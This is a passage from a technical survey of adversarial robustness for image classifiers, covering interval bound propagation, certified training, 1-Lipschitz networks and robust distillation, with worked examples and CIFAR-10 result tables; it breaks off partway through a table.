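μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval.

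Suppose the linear example becomes one of two hidden units in a small network, with the same input (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) and budget 0.1:

- The first unit has weights (2, −1, 0.5). Its centre is 0.9 and its radius 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, so its interval is [0.55, 1.25]. The ReLU changes nothing, because the whole interval is positive.
- The second unit has weights (1, 1, −1). Its centre is 0 and its radius 0.3, and the ReLU turns [−0.3, 0.3] into [0, 0.3].

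Suppose the margin, the correct logit minus the wrong one, equals the first unit's output minus twice the second's. The margin is 0.9 on the clean input, as before, and the intervals give it a lower bound of 0.55 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.05.

Training applies the ordinary cross-entropy to these worst-case logits. If m_k is the lower bound on the correct logit minus the logit of class k, the loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(−m_k)), summed over the wrong classes

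In the example it is log(1 + exp(0.05)) = 0.718. That is above log 2, so IBP fails to certify the prediction.

Early in training the intervals can be enormous. The original 2019 method therefore raised ε gradually over hundreds of epochs while shifting weight from the clean loss to the bounded one, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Later work shortened this schedule by initialising the network better.

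### Why the bounds are loose

The small network is robust at this input. Its true worst-case margin is 0.35, at the attacked input (0.3, 0.3, 0.5), where the loss is 0.533. IBP gives a bound of −0.05 because it computes each unit's range separately and doesn't track which inputs produce each value. It combines the first unit's lowest value, which needs a first input of 0.3, with the second unit's highest value, which needs a first input of 0.5, although no image can have both.

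IBP's error compounds with depth. For example, if a layer turns two values into their sum and their difference, applying it twice returns the original values doubled. The true radius therefore doubles, but IBP doubles the radius at each layer and so quadruples it. After ten such layers, IBP's radius is 32 times the true radius.

A verifier can tighten the bounds after training with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases wherever a ReLU might be on or off. If the second unit in the example is off, the margin is at least 0.55. If it is on, the margin simplifies to −3x₂ + 2.5x₃, which is at least 0.35. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves the prediction robust. But the number of cases can double with every uncertain unit, so researchers set a time limit, often 1,000 seconds per image, and count unresolved images as uncertified. Certified accuracy can depend heavily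 on the verifier. For one published CIFAR-10 network, Kaulen and colleagues list a certified accuracy at 2/255 of 51.35% with a fast verifier and 63.24% with branch and bound.

### The cost in clean accuracy

IBP training penalises wide intervals even when no attack can exploit them. In the example, the prediction is already safe, but the loss of 0.718 still pushes the network to rely less on its second unit. The radius depends on the absolute values of the weights, so positive and negative weights both widen the interval, even when their effects would cancel in the real network. To keep the intervals narrow, the network therefore needs smaller weights and fewer interacting features, which rules out many functions that would separate the classes well.

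Training against provable bounds greatly reduces clean accuracy. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a seven-layer convolutional network on PGD examples at 8/255 and got 78.16% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. With IBP training, the same architecture reached 50.98% in one of the best configurations Kaulen and colleagues found.

Training on bounds tighter than IBP's has usually given worse results. Tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to optimise. Networks trained with IBP also learn weights for which its intervals are fairly accurate. CROWN-IBP, a partial exception, uses IBP for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output, then often returns to plain IBP as training proceeds.

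### Mixing attacked and bounded losses

The attacked loss is too optimistic for a proof and the IBP loss too pessimistic for good accuracy, so newer methods train on something in between. A parameter α sets the position, with pure adversarial training at 0 and pure IBP at 1. Three versions are common:

- MTL-IBP averages the two losses, as (1 − α) × attacked loss + α × IBP loss.
- CC-IBP averages the attacked margins and the IBP margins in the same proportions, then computes one cross-entropy from the result.
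- SABR runs IBP on a smaller box inside the budget, placed around the attacked input.

In the example, MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.626. CC-IBP averages the margins 0.35 and −0.05 to get 0.15, for a loss of 0.621. A SABR box of half the usual radius has its centre at (0.35, 0.25, 0.55), and its lowest margin is also 0.15. It matches CC-IBP exactly because the network is simple. All three losses are below log 2, so training pushes less to change a prediction that was already safe.

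These compromise losses can fall below the true worst-case loss when the attack is weak, so they provide no guarantee during training. Any proof of robustness has to come from a verifier afterwards.

The compromise works very well at small perturbation budgets. Kaulen and colleagues used automated searches to retune four methods on the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255, switching from IBP to MTL-IBP raised certified accuracy from 55.99% to 64.54% and clean accuracy from 69.18% to 79.87%. At 8/255, certified accuracy stayed at about 35.3% and clean accuracy rose by only three points. They conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled.

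### Networks with Lipschitz constant 1

Another way to prove robustness is to limit the network's sensitivity by construction. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. This limit holds for all inputs, whereas a gradient penalty acts only at or near the training images.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, set out the resulting certificate. If the logits have a known constant L, measured in the same norm as the perturbation, the predicted label cannot change within a radius of

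(largest logit − second-largest logit) / (cL)

where c is √2 for the ℓ2 norm and 2 for ℓ∞. The constant c is there because a perturbation can lower the winning logit and raise its rival at the same time.

The linear classifier has a single score, so it doesn't need c. Its score changes by at most 3.5 times the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation, which gives a certified radius of 0.9/3.5 = 0.257. This is exactly the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Multiplying the weights by 100, which made FGSM fail, multiplies both the score and the constant 3.5 by 100, so the certified radius stays the same.

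For a deep network, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on L. After ordinary training this product is usually so large that the certified radius is tiny. 1-Lipschitz networks are therefore built from layers whose constants are at most 1. Under the ℓ2 norm, this requires the largest singular value of each linear layer to be at most 1, and ReLU already satisfies the condition. Certifying an image then takes a single forward pass, with no branch and bound. Training still has to produce large margins, and the certificate underestimates the distance to the decision boundary wherever the logits change more slowly than the bound allows.

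Many of these networks target ℓ2 perturbations. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach up to billions of weights and reports better results than earlier networks on every measure except certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 108/255 (about 0.42), where an older network with 136 million weights leads with 49.0%. SortNet, which targets ℓ∞ perturbations, builds its layers from ℓ∞ distances. Its certified accuracy is unusually high at 8/255 (40.39%) but far below MTL-IBP's at 2/255.

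### Adding a robust teacher

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combine a bound with a teacher. Their method, AD-CERT, uses the loss

(1 − α) · KL(t(x) ‖ f(x′)) + α · IBP loss

The first term is the standard robustness distillation loss. The teacher is adversarially trained and has the same seven-layer architecture as the student. AD-CERT is therefore the same as MTL-IBP, except that the attacked term uses the teacher's soft labels instead of the correct class.

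De Palma's earlier method, CC-Dist, brings the teacher in differently. It adds to the CC-IBP loss a penalty on the squared distance between the student's and the teacher's activations just before the last layer, using both attacked inputs and interval bounds. Melis and colleagues compare the methods on three datasets, with published figures for the rivals. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy:

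| Dataset and budget | MTL-IBP, no teacher | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.18% / 98.37% | – | 99.25% / 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74% / 93.90% | – | 98.85% / 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% / 64.41% | 81.55% / 64.60% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% / 35.41% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% / 27.73% | 43.78% / 27.88% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

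AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every row, but its lead over MTL-IBP is always less than 0.7 points. Its clean accuracy is four points higher than MTL-IBP's on Tiny-ImageNet and slightly lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT wherever both have results.

Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT beats CC-Dist by up to 5.40 points of certified accuracy in a controlled comparison. The real difference is probably smaller, because they ran CC-Dist with the settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-Dist reached 59.80% at 2/255 in their comparison, whereas De Palma's six runs averaged 64.43%.

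The bounded part of the CC-Dist loss makes the student verifiable, and the teacher mostly helps with accuracy. De Palma ran a verifier on the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images and could certify only 1.2% of them for the teacher at 2/255 and none at 8/255. The CC-Dist students reached 64.4% and 35.8% on the same images. In De Palma's repeated runs at 2/255, adding the teacher to CC-IBP raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point and certified accuracy did not change measurably.

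The teacher's robustness also seems to matter less than expected. At 8/255, when Melis and colleagues replaced the robust teacher with an ordinarily trained one, certified accuracy fell only from 35.85% to 35.37%. Soft labels from any competent teacher may account for part of the gain.

Careful tuning can do as much as a teacher. On Tiny-ImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues' retuned MTL-IBP reaches 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy, well above AD-CERT's 28.19% certified. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their retuned SABR reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, about level with CC-Dist. These figures are somewhat inflated because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is common in the field, and their networks did worse when tuned on separate images. They also ran 300 tuning trials per method and benchmark, while Melis and colleagues did little tuning. Combining the routes clearly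 works, but measuring fairly what the teacher adds would require the same tuning with and without a teacher.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table below gives results for ℓ∞ perturbations, again with clean accuracy first. Where Kaulen and colleagues give two configurations, it shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | 2/255 | 8/255 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | Kaulen and colleagues |
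| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% | De Palma |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| SortNet (1-Lipschitz) | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |

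RobustBench lists the original CROWN-IBP network from 2020 with 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.24% provable accuracy at 8/255. In the six years since, the best certified accuracy of ReLU networks at this budget has risen by less than four points, though clean accuracy has risen by about nine. De Palma notes that generated images also help 1-Lipschitz networks, so SortNet's 40.39% may not be the limit for them.

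Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so the certified accuracies above are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's 73.71%. For the original CROWN-IBP network, AutoAttack gives 32.64%, which places the true value within a range of 0.4 points. The range is much wider for most adversarially trained networks. De Palma's teacher at 8/255 has 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack and no certified images among the 500 tested, while its student has 36.80% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy. The two networks' ranges overlap, so these results don't show which one is more robust.

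Comparing AutoAttack figures with each other is fairer. AD-CERT's network has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about half the leaderboard's best, although the leading network is far larger and was trained on far more images. A certified figure can prove that one network is more robust than another only when it exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% is higher than the 38.50% that CURE, the curvature penalty, achieves under AutoAttack, so SortNet is certainly more robust on the CIFAR-10 test set at that budget.

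## Distillation from a robust teacher

AD-CERT and CC-Dist use a teacher to support a loss that already includes provable bounds. Plain robustness distillation uses no bounds, and in its purest form it uses no correct labels either, so the student learns only from the teacher's output probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced distillation in 2015 to compress a large network into a small one. The first attempt to use it as a defence started from a teacher that was not robust, and it failed.

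### Defensive distillation

Distillation usually softens the probabilities with a temperature τ, a number that divides the logits before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k/τ) / (exp(z_1/τ) + … + exp(z_K/τ))

At τ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together. With two classes, a prediction of 0.8 at temperature 1 becomes 0.667 at temperature 2 and 0.512 at temperature 30.

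Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained two networks with the same architecture, one after the other:

1. Train the first network on the correct labels, with a high temperature in its softmax.
2. Record its output probabilities for every training image at that temperature.
3. Train the second network on these soft labels, at the same temperature.
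4. Set the temperature back to 1 and classify new images with the second network.

One attack changes a small number of pixels so that the classifier predicts a class of the attacker's choice. Defensive distillation cut this attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

The supporting argument was that a high temperature shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the pixels. This is true for fixed logits, but training at a high temperature changes them. To give a confident prediction when its logits are divided by 100, a network has to learn logits about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the absolute logits of an MNIST image summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482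 in one distilled at temperature 100.

The result is gradient masking, as in the linear example with its weights multiplied by 100. Papernot and colleagues had reported that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and they thought this explained their success. But their own analysis gave a reason for doubt, because the second network's loss is lowest when its outputs equal the first network's, and the first network was not robust.

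Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack with small changes. When the original version followed the gradients of the logits, it gave equal importance to every change in a logit, including changes in very negative logits that hardly affect the probabilities. Following the gradients of the probabilities didn't work either, because those gradients had vanished. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restored them. On a distilled network, the repaired attack reached its chosen class on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that this comparison is slightly unfair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, added three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and undistilled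 networks.

### Adversarially robust distillation

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* confirms that an ordinary teacher has no robustness to pass on. A ResNet-18 distilled from an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 had 94.92% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. The method it introduces, ARD, takes an adversarially trained teacher instead and attacks the student during training. On CIFAR-10, one iteration goes like this:

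1. Give the teacher the clean images and keep its output probabilities. The teacher's weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Attack the student with ten PGD steps of size 2/255, from a random start within 8/255. The attack raises the student's cross-entropy on the correct label, and the teacher plays no part in it.
3. Give the student the attacked images, and compare its outputs with the teacher's outputs for the clean versions.
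4. Update the student's weights to reduce the difference.

Writing t_τ and f_τ for the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature τ, the loss is

α·τ²·KL(t_τ(x) ‖ f_τ(x′)) + (1 − α)·CE(f_τ(x), y)

In most of the experiments, α is 1, which removes the correct label from the loss, though the attack still uses it. The temperature is 30 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for CIFAR-100.

Unlike in defensive distillation, the high temperature does not inflate the logits here. The teacher learned at temperature 1, so its logits have their ordinary size, and a student that matches them after both sets are divided by 30 also matches them without the division.

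Suppose a teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 in the linear example, where the attacked student gives it 0.634. At temperature 1, the gradient of the loss pushes the student's score up with a strength of 0.8 − 0.634 = 0.166, compared with 1 − 0.634 = 0.366 under a hard label. One step with learning rate 1 changes the weights to (2.050, −0.950, 0.583), less than half as far as adversarial training moved them. The push falls to zero when the attacked student reaches 0.8 and reverses beyond that, whereas a hard label keeps pushing the score up at any probability below 1.

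At temperature 30 the two networks' probabilities are 0.5116 and 0.5046, and the gradient is tiny before scaling. Multiplying by τ² raises it to 0.209, almost exactly a quarter of the difference between their logits (1.386 and 0.55). At high temperatures, the loss is therefore close to a squared error between logits. The choice of temperature seems to matter little in practice. For one student, five temperatures between 1 and 50 gave robust accuracies from 48.8% to 50.4%, with no clear trend.

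With more than two classes, the teacher's output also specifies how to divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes, whereas a hard label assigns zero to all of them.

### Distillation on clean images alone

If the teacher's outputs are what matters, perhaps the student needs no attacks at all. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* tests this by training students only on clean images, with the teacher's outputs as targets. MobileNetV2 is a compact architecture for phones with 2.3 million weights, compared with 11.2 million for ResNet-18 and 46.2 million for WideResNet-34-10. Robust accuracy is again under twenty-step PGD:

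| Teacher | Teacher: clean / robust | Student | Student: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% / 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% / 40.13% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% / 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 84.41% / 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% / 5.46% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% / 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% / 21.69% |

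The first two students were trained without attacked images and kept 86% to 90% of the teacher's robust accuracy. The other two kept far less, although their teachers were more robust. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%. Distillation on clean images can therefore preserve robustness, but whether it does depends heavily on the teacher.

The transfer is also sensitive to the loss and to data augmentation. Giving the correct labels a weight of 1% in the loss lowered the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%, and a weight of 5% lowered it to 9.65%. Cropping and flipping the training images raised robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%, presumably because the student then saw the teacher's outputs for many more inputs.

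In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025) extend the idea to several teachers, each trained against a different attack. The student is trained only on clean images, and for each image the method gives more weight to teachers whose logits align better with the student's. They tested it only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), which are much easier to defend than CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether more teachers would fix the failures in the table.

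### What the teacher's outputs contain

A student trained on clean images can get robustness only from the teacher's outputs, so this kind of training is a good way to study those outputs. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, altered the outputs in controlled ways and measured how much robustness remained.

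Their teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 41.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the first two attacks of AutoAttack. A student of the same architecture, trained to match its logits on clean images, reached 30.4%. That is a smaller share of the teacher's robustness than the ResNet-18 student in the table kept, and the stronger attacks may be part of the reason. They then trained further students on altered logits:

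| Targets for the student | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's logits, unaltered | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Largest logit kept, the other nine shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's logit values, ordinary network's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

Shuffling all of the teacher's logits except the largest keeps its prediction and confidence but removes its information about which classes are similar. This eliminated more than half the robustness. Leaving the top three logits in place preserved almost 80% of it, and leaving the top seven preserved 99%. Most of the ten classes therefore matter for each image, even those to which the teacher assigns little probability.

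The teacher misclassified 19.6% of its own training images. Seguin and colleagues swapped two logits in each of those cases to give the correct class the highest logit. More surprisingly, the student then lost practically all its robustness (third row), so the 13.3% that remained with shuffled targets had come from the teacher's mistakes. These mistakes show which classes look alike to a robust network, and the shuffled targets contained no other information of this kind. The result also explains why a small weight on the correct labels reduces robustness so much.

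The hybrid targets in the last row use the robust teacher's logit values for each image, but an ordinary network decides which class gets which value. Adversarially trained networks are known to have low confidence, and earlier defences tried to imitate this by smoothing the labels or penalising large logits. The hybrid targets match the teacher's confidence exactly, but the student trained on them was not robust on a single test image. Seguin and colleagues conclude that simple penalties on the logits are unlikely to produce robust networks.

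They also found that teachers trained for more than about 100 epochs stayed robust themselves but could no longer pass their robustness on. They attribute this to overfitting: late in training, the gap between the largest logit and the next grows on training images, so the soft labels come to resemble hard ones. The failure of the adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 looks similar, since its student's clean accuracy, 92.49%, is eight points higher than its own and close to what ordinary training would give. (How to choose a teacher is a larger question, which involves more than the stopping point.)

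All these experiments leave attacks out of training, and their results do not carry over directly to ARD. When *Adversarially Robust Distillation* used ordinarily trained teachers in the full ARD loss, the MobileNetV2 students still reached 42.5% and 44.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.4% for a student of a robust teacher and 46.9% for plain adversarial training, which uses hard labels. Most of an ARD student's robustness therefore comes from the attacks. The robust teacher adds about six points over the better ordinary teacher, and ordinary teachers do slightly worse than hard labels.

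### What later methods changed

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) treats the earlier training losses as forms of distillation too. TRADES trains the attacked prediction to match the network's own clean prediction, so the network is its own teacher. In the linear example that target is 0.711, so the pull on the attacked score is 0.077, weaker than the 0.166 from the separate teacher. Because a separate teacher is fixed, its clean prediction also does not lose confidence during training, as the network's own does in TRADES.

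Their method, RSLAD (robust soft label adversarial distillation), removes the correct labels entirely. The loss is

(1 − α)·KL(t(x) ‖ f(x)) + α·KL(t(x) ‖ f(x′))

The attack also looks for the input where the student differs most from the teacher's prediction on the clean input. The temperature is 1, because Zi and colleagues found that it no longer needed to be higher. For the clean input in the linear example, the pull drops from 0.289 under a hard label to 0.089. With the same WideResNet-34-10 teacher, RSLAD raised AutoAttack accuracy from ARD's 49.19% to 51.49% for a ResNet-18 student, and from 48.34% to 50.17% for a MobileNetV2 student. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* had also tried an attack based on the KL divergence and found that it lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness, so the soft labels in the loss may account for more of the gain than the new attack.

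IAD (introspective adversarial distillation) trusts the teacher only in part. The attacked images come from attacks on the student, and the teacher may get some of them wrong as well. IAD therefore measures the probability q that the teacher gives the correct class on the attacked image, and uses

q^β·KL(t(x) ‖ f(x′)) + (1 − q^β)·KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

The less reliable the teacher is on an image, the more the student relies on its own clean prediction. If q is 0.7 and β is 1 in the linear example, the effective target is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.711 = 0.773, and the pull is 0.139. IAD was designed for a teacher and a student of the same size. Zi and colleagues tested it with a larger teacher and measured 49.10% for the ResNet-18 student and 48.40% for the MobileNetV2 student, no better than ARD.

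AdaAD (adaptive adversarial distillation) gives the teacher and student the same perturbed image and searches within the perturbation budget for the point where their predictions differ most. The student then learns to match the teacher's prediction at that point. The target is therefore the teacher's actual output near each image, including any mistakes it makes there, rather than a constant output around the image. Each attack step also requires a gradient through the teacher, which adds computation.

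IGDM (indirect gradient distillation module) is a loss term that can be added to any of these methods. It trains the student to match the teacher's input gradient as well as its outputs. Matching the gradients directly would need double backpropagation, so IGDM compares how much the two networks' outputs change between nearby perturbed inputs. To first order, that change is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the inputs. In the linear example, the student's score falls by 0.35 from the clean input to the attacked one. If a teacher's score fell by only 0.20 over the same step, IGDM would train the student to be less sensitive, which matching the teacher's output at a single input does not guarantee.

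LTD (low-temperature distillation) sets separate, fixed temperatures for the teacher and student and keeps the teacher's relatively low. In ARD both networks use the same temperature, so its value hardly matters. With separate temperatures, the student has to reproduce the teacher's softened values themselves, and a high teacher temperature could produce a target such as 0.512, which would carry almost no information about the class.

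Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, search jointly for two perturbed images, one that attacks the student and one that leaves the teacher at least as confident in the correct class as it was on the clean image. The search makes the student's prediction on its image and the teacher's prediction on the other as different as possible. The student is then trained on its own image, with the teacher's predictions on both images as targets. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using both targets gave 52.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, and using either alone gave about 51.8%. Finding the teacher's image first and then the student's gave 51.01%, so the joint search contributes more than the second target.

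### Matching internal layers

The output of a CIFAR-10 network is only ten numbers per image, whereas its hidden layers contain thousands. Takahashi, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *ARDIR*, train the student to match these as well. The loss is

(1 − β)·KL(t(x) ‖ f(x′)) + β·D(f(x′), t(x))

where D compares the two networks' activations in every layer, after rescaling them so that large layers don't dominate. CC-Dist, the certified method, does something similar with the last hidden layer only.

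They used the same 18-layer architecture for teacher and student, which makes layers easy to compare and rules out a larger teacher as the cause of any gain. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.87% | 44.94% |
| ARD | 48.24% | 46.83% |
| ARDIR | 50.14% | 49.44% |

On CIFAR-10, matching the outputs alone gained 0.4 points, and matching the internal layers gained another 1.9. These margins may be slightly too large, because Takahashi and colleagues chose β based on accuracy under AutoAttack on the test set. They also replaced the teacher's output with the correct label whenever the teacher was wrong. This kind of correction destroyed robustness in Seguin and colleagues' experiments, so it may have weakened the ARD baseline.

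Even with an ordinarily trained teacher, ARDIR reached 49.01% on CIFAR-10, higher than both adversarial training and ARD. Some of the benefit therefore does not come from the teacher's robustness.

They also tried giving the teacher images perturbed to fool it, assuming that its outputs on these would best reflect its robustness. The ARD student then had 58.34% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, the highest of any method they tested, but only 47.21% under AutoAttack, below plain adversarial training. They suspect gradient obfuscation. AdaAD also gives the teacher perturbed images but does not have this problem. In the tests by Li and colleagues, its accuracy falls by about four points from PGD to AutoAttack, the same as for RSLAD. One difference is that AdaAD gives both networks the same perturbed image, so the student's target is the teacher's output on the image the student receives.

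### Gains over direct training at the same size

The original ARD experiments compared students with adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. A MobileNetV2 distilled from a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 kept 50.42% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 46.90% for adversarial training and 44.79% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, with a weight of 7% on the correct labels, the student's robust accuracy was 27.64%, compared with 22.80% for adversarial training and 28.36% for its much larger teacher.

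A ResNet-18 seemed to gain nearly seven points from a teacher of its own architecture, rising from 44.46% to 51.21%. That baseline looks too low, since it is less robust than the adversarially trained MobileNetV2, which has a fifth as many weights. Robust overfitting probably accounts for some of the difference. Takahashi and colleagues used the best checkpoint of each network and found a gain of 0.4 points under AutoAttack from the same kind of self-distillation.

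Distillation does seem to protect against robust overfitting. In the tests by Zi and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 fell from 45.83% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint to 43.64% at its last, while the RSLAD student went only from 51.49% to 51.32%. (The network trained with TRADES didn't decline either.)

A more recent comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who reran all the rival methods themselves. CGARD is their own method. Their teacher is a WideResNet-34-10 with 54.33% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.19% on CIFAR-100. They trained it with squeeze training, a form of adversarial training that uses both the highest-loss and the lowest-loss perturbation of each image. PeerAiD trains a second network alongside the student and specialises it in the attacks on that student. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

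| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.50% / 48.04% | 79.99% / 45.11% | 57.52% / 24.68% | 56.00% / 23.25% |
| TRADES | 82.78% / 47.63% | 80.98% / 46.51% | 56.32% / 22.69% | 56.82% / 23.18% |
| Squeeze training | 83.43% / 50.01% | 80.05% / 47.12% | 55.75% / 26.04% | 54.53% / 24.64% |
| ARD | 83.29% / 50.01% | 81.80% / 48.67% | 58.44% / 26.42% | 57.25% / 26.02% |
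| IAD | 82.84% / 50.10% | 81.44% / 48.06% | 57.82% / 26.80% | 57.41% / 26.36% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% / 51.49% | 83.11% / 50.28% | 56.55% / 28.00% | 56.78% / 26.94% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% / 52.02% | 83.86% / 49.95% | 58.91% / 27.80% | 57.95% / 25.55% |
| PeerAiD | 82.63% / 50.25% | 82.12% / 48.76% | 56.76% / 27.97% | 56.67% / 26.92% |
| CGARD | 82.96% / 52.46% | 82.19% / 50.86% | 56.93% / 28.49% | 56.79% / 27.66% |

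Every distilled student is more robust than a network of the same size trained with PGD or TRADES. Compared with PGD training, ARD gains 1.7 to 3.6 points, RSLAD 3.3 to 5.2 and CGARD 3.8 to 5.8. The smaller network gains more on both datasets with all three methods.

Squeeze training is a fairer baseline than PGD training, because the teacher was trained with it and a small network can be too. A ResNet-18 trained this way matches the ARD student on CIFAR-10 without any teacher. Compared with squeeze training alone, ARD gains between zero and 1.6 points, RSLAD between 1.5 and 3.2, and CGARD between 2.5 and 3.7. The later methods still have a clear advantage, but roughly two points of the gain over PGD training come from the method used to train the teacher.

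The order among the later methods is much less certain. AdaAD beats RSLAD in one of the four settings and loses in the other three. CGARD leads in all four, but by only 0.4 to 0.7 points over the next-best method, and the CGARD paper gives a single figure for each setting. Other researchers have measured differences of 0.2 to 0.4 points between repeated runs of the same method, so independent repetitions would be useful.

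More training data can improve a small network's robustness more than distillation from any of these teachers. The ResNet-18 that Gowal and colleagues trained directly on generated images is six points more robust than the best ResNet-18 student in the table, and also more robust than the teacher. The students in the table used only the standard training images, so the comparison doesn't show whether a teacher would still help once data are plentiful.

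The newest work also tries to get many students out of one training run, so that a phone and a server, for example, could use different ones. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) builds a single network whose width and depth can vary, so that it contains more than 10¹⁹ smaller networks with shared weights. The largest version serves as the teacher, and the RSLAD loss trains the smaller ones. When students were sampled at random during training, even the most accurate of 2,000 students had about 13 points less clean accuracy than a separately trained ResNet-50. *ProARD* therefore introduces smaller students in three stages, varying first the width, then the depth, and finally the width inside each block. This raised accuracy by 13% and robustness by 14% compared with random sampling.

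## When a robust teacher helps and when it harms

The most robust networks available often make poor teachers. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) distilled each of fifteen networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard into a ResNet-18 with six methods, including ARD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM. The strongest teacher, the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues, had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its students averaged only 43.17%. The best students averaged 51.87%, although their teacher, a network trained with low-temperature distillation (LTD), had only 56.94% accuracy.

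Without a teacher, TRADES reached 46.46% and PGD training reached 40.85%. The PGD figure is so low that it almost certainly comes from the end of training, after robust overfitting had set in.

Weak teachers are not reliably better either. Across the fifteen teachers, the correlation between a teacher's robust accuracy and its students' average is about −0.3, so a teacher's robustness is a poor predictor of how robust its students will be.

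### Why size does not explain it

Zi and colleagues noticed in 2021 that students improve with stronger teachers only up to a point, after which even stronger teachers make them worse. They called this robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap, in which a small student can't fully imitate a very large teacher.

If that were the whole explanation, teachers of the same size should do about equally well. These eight of the fifteen do not (all accuracies are under AutoAttack, and the last column is explained below):

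| Teacher | Weights | Teacher's accuracy | Students' average | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 43.17% | 20% |
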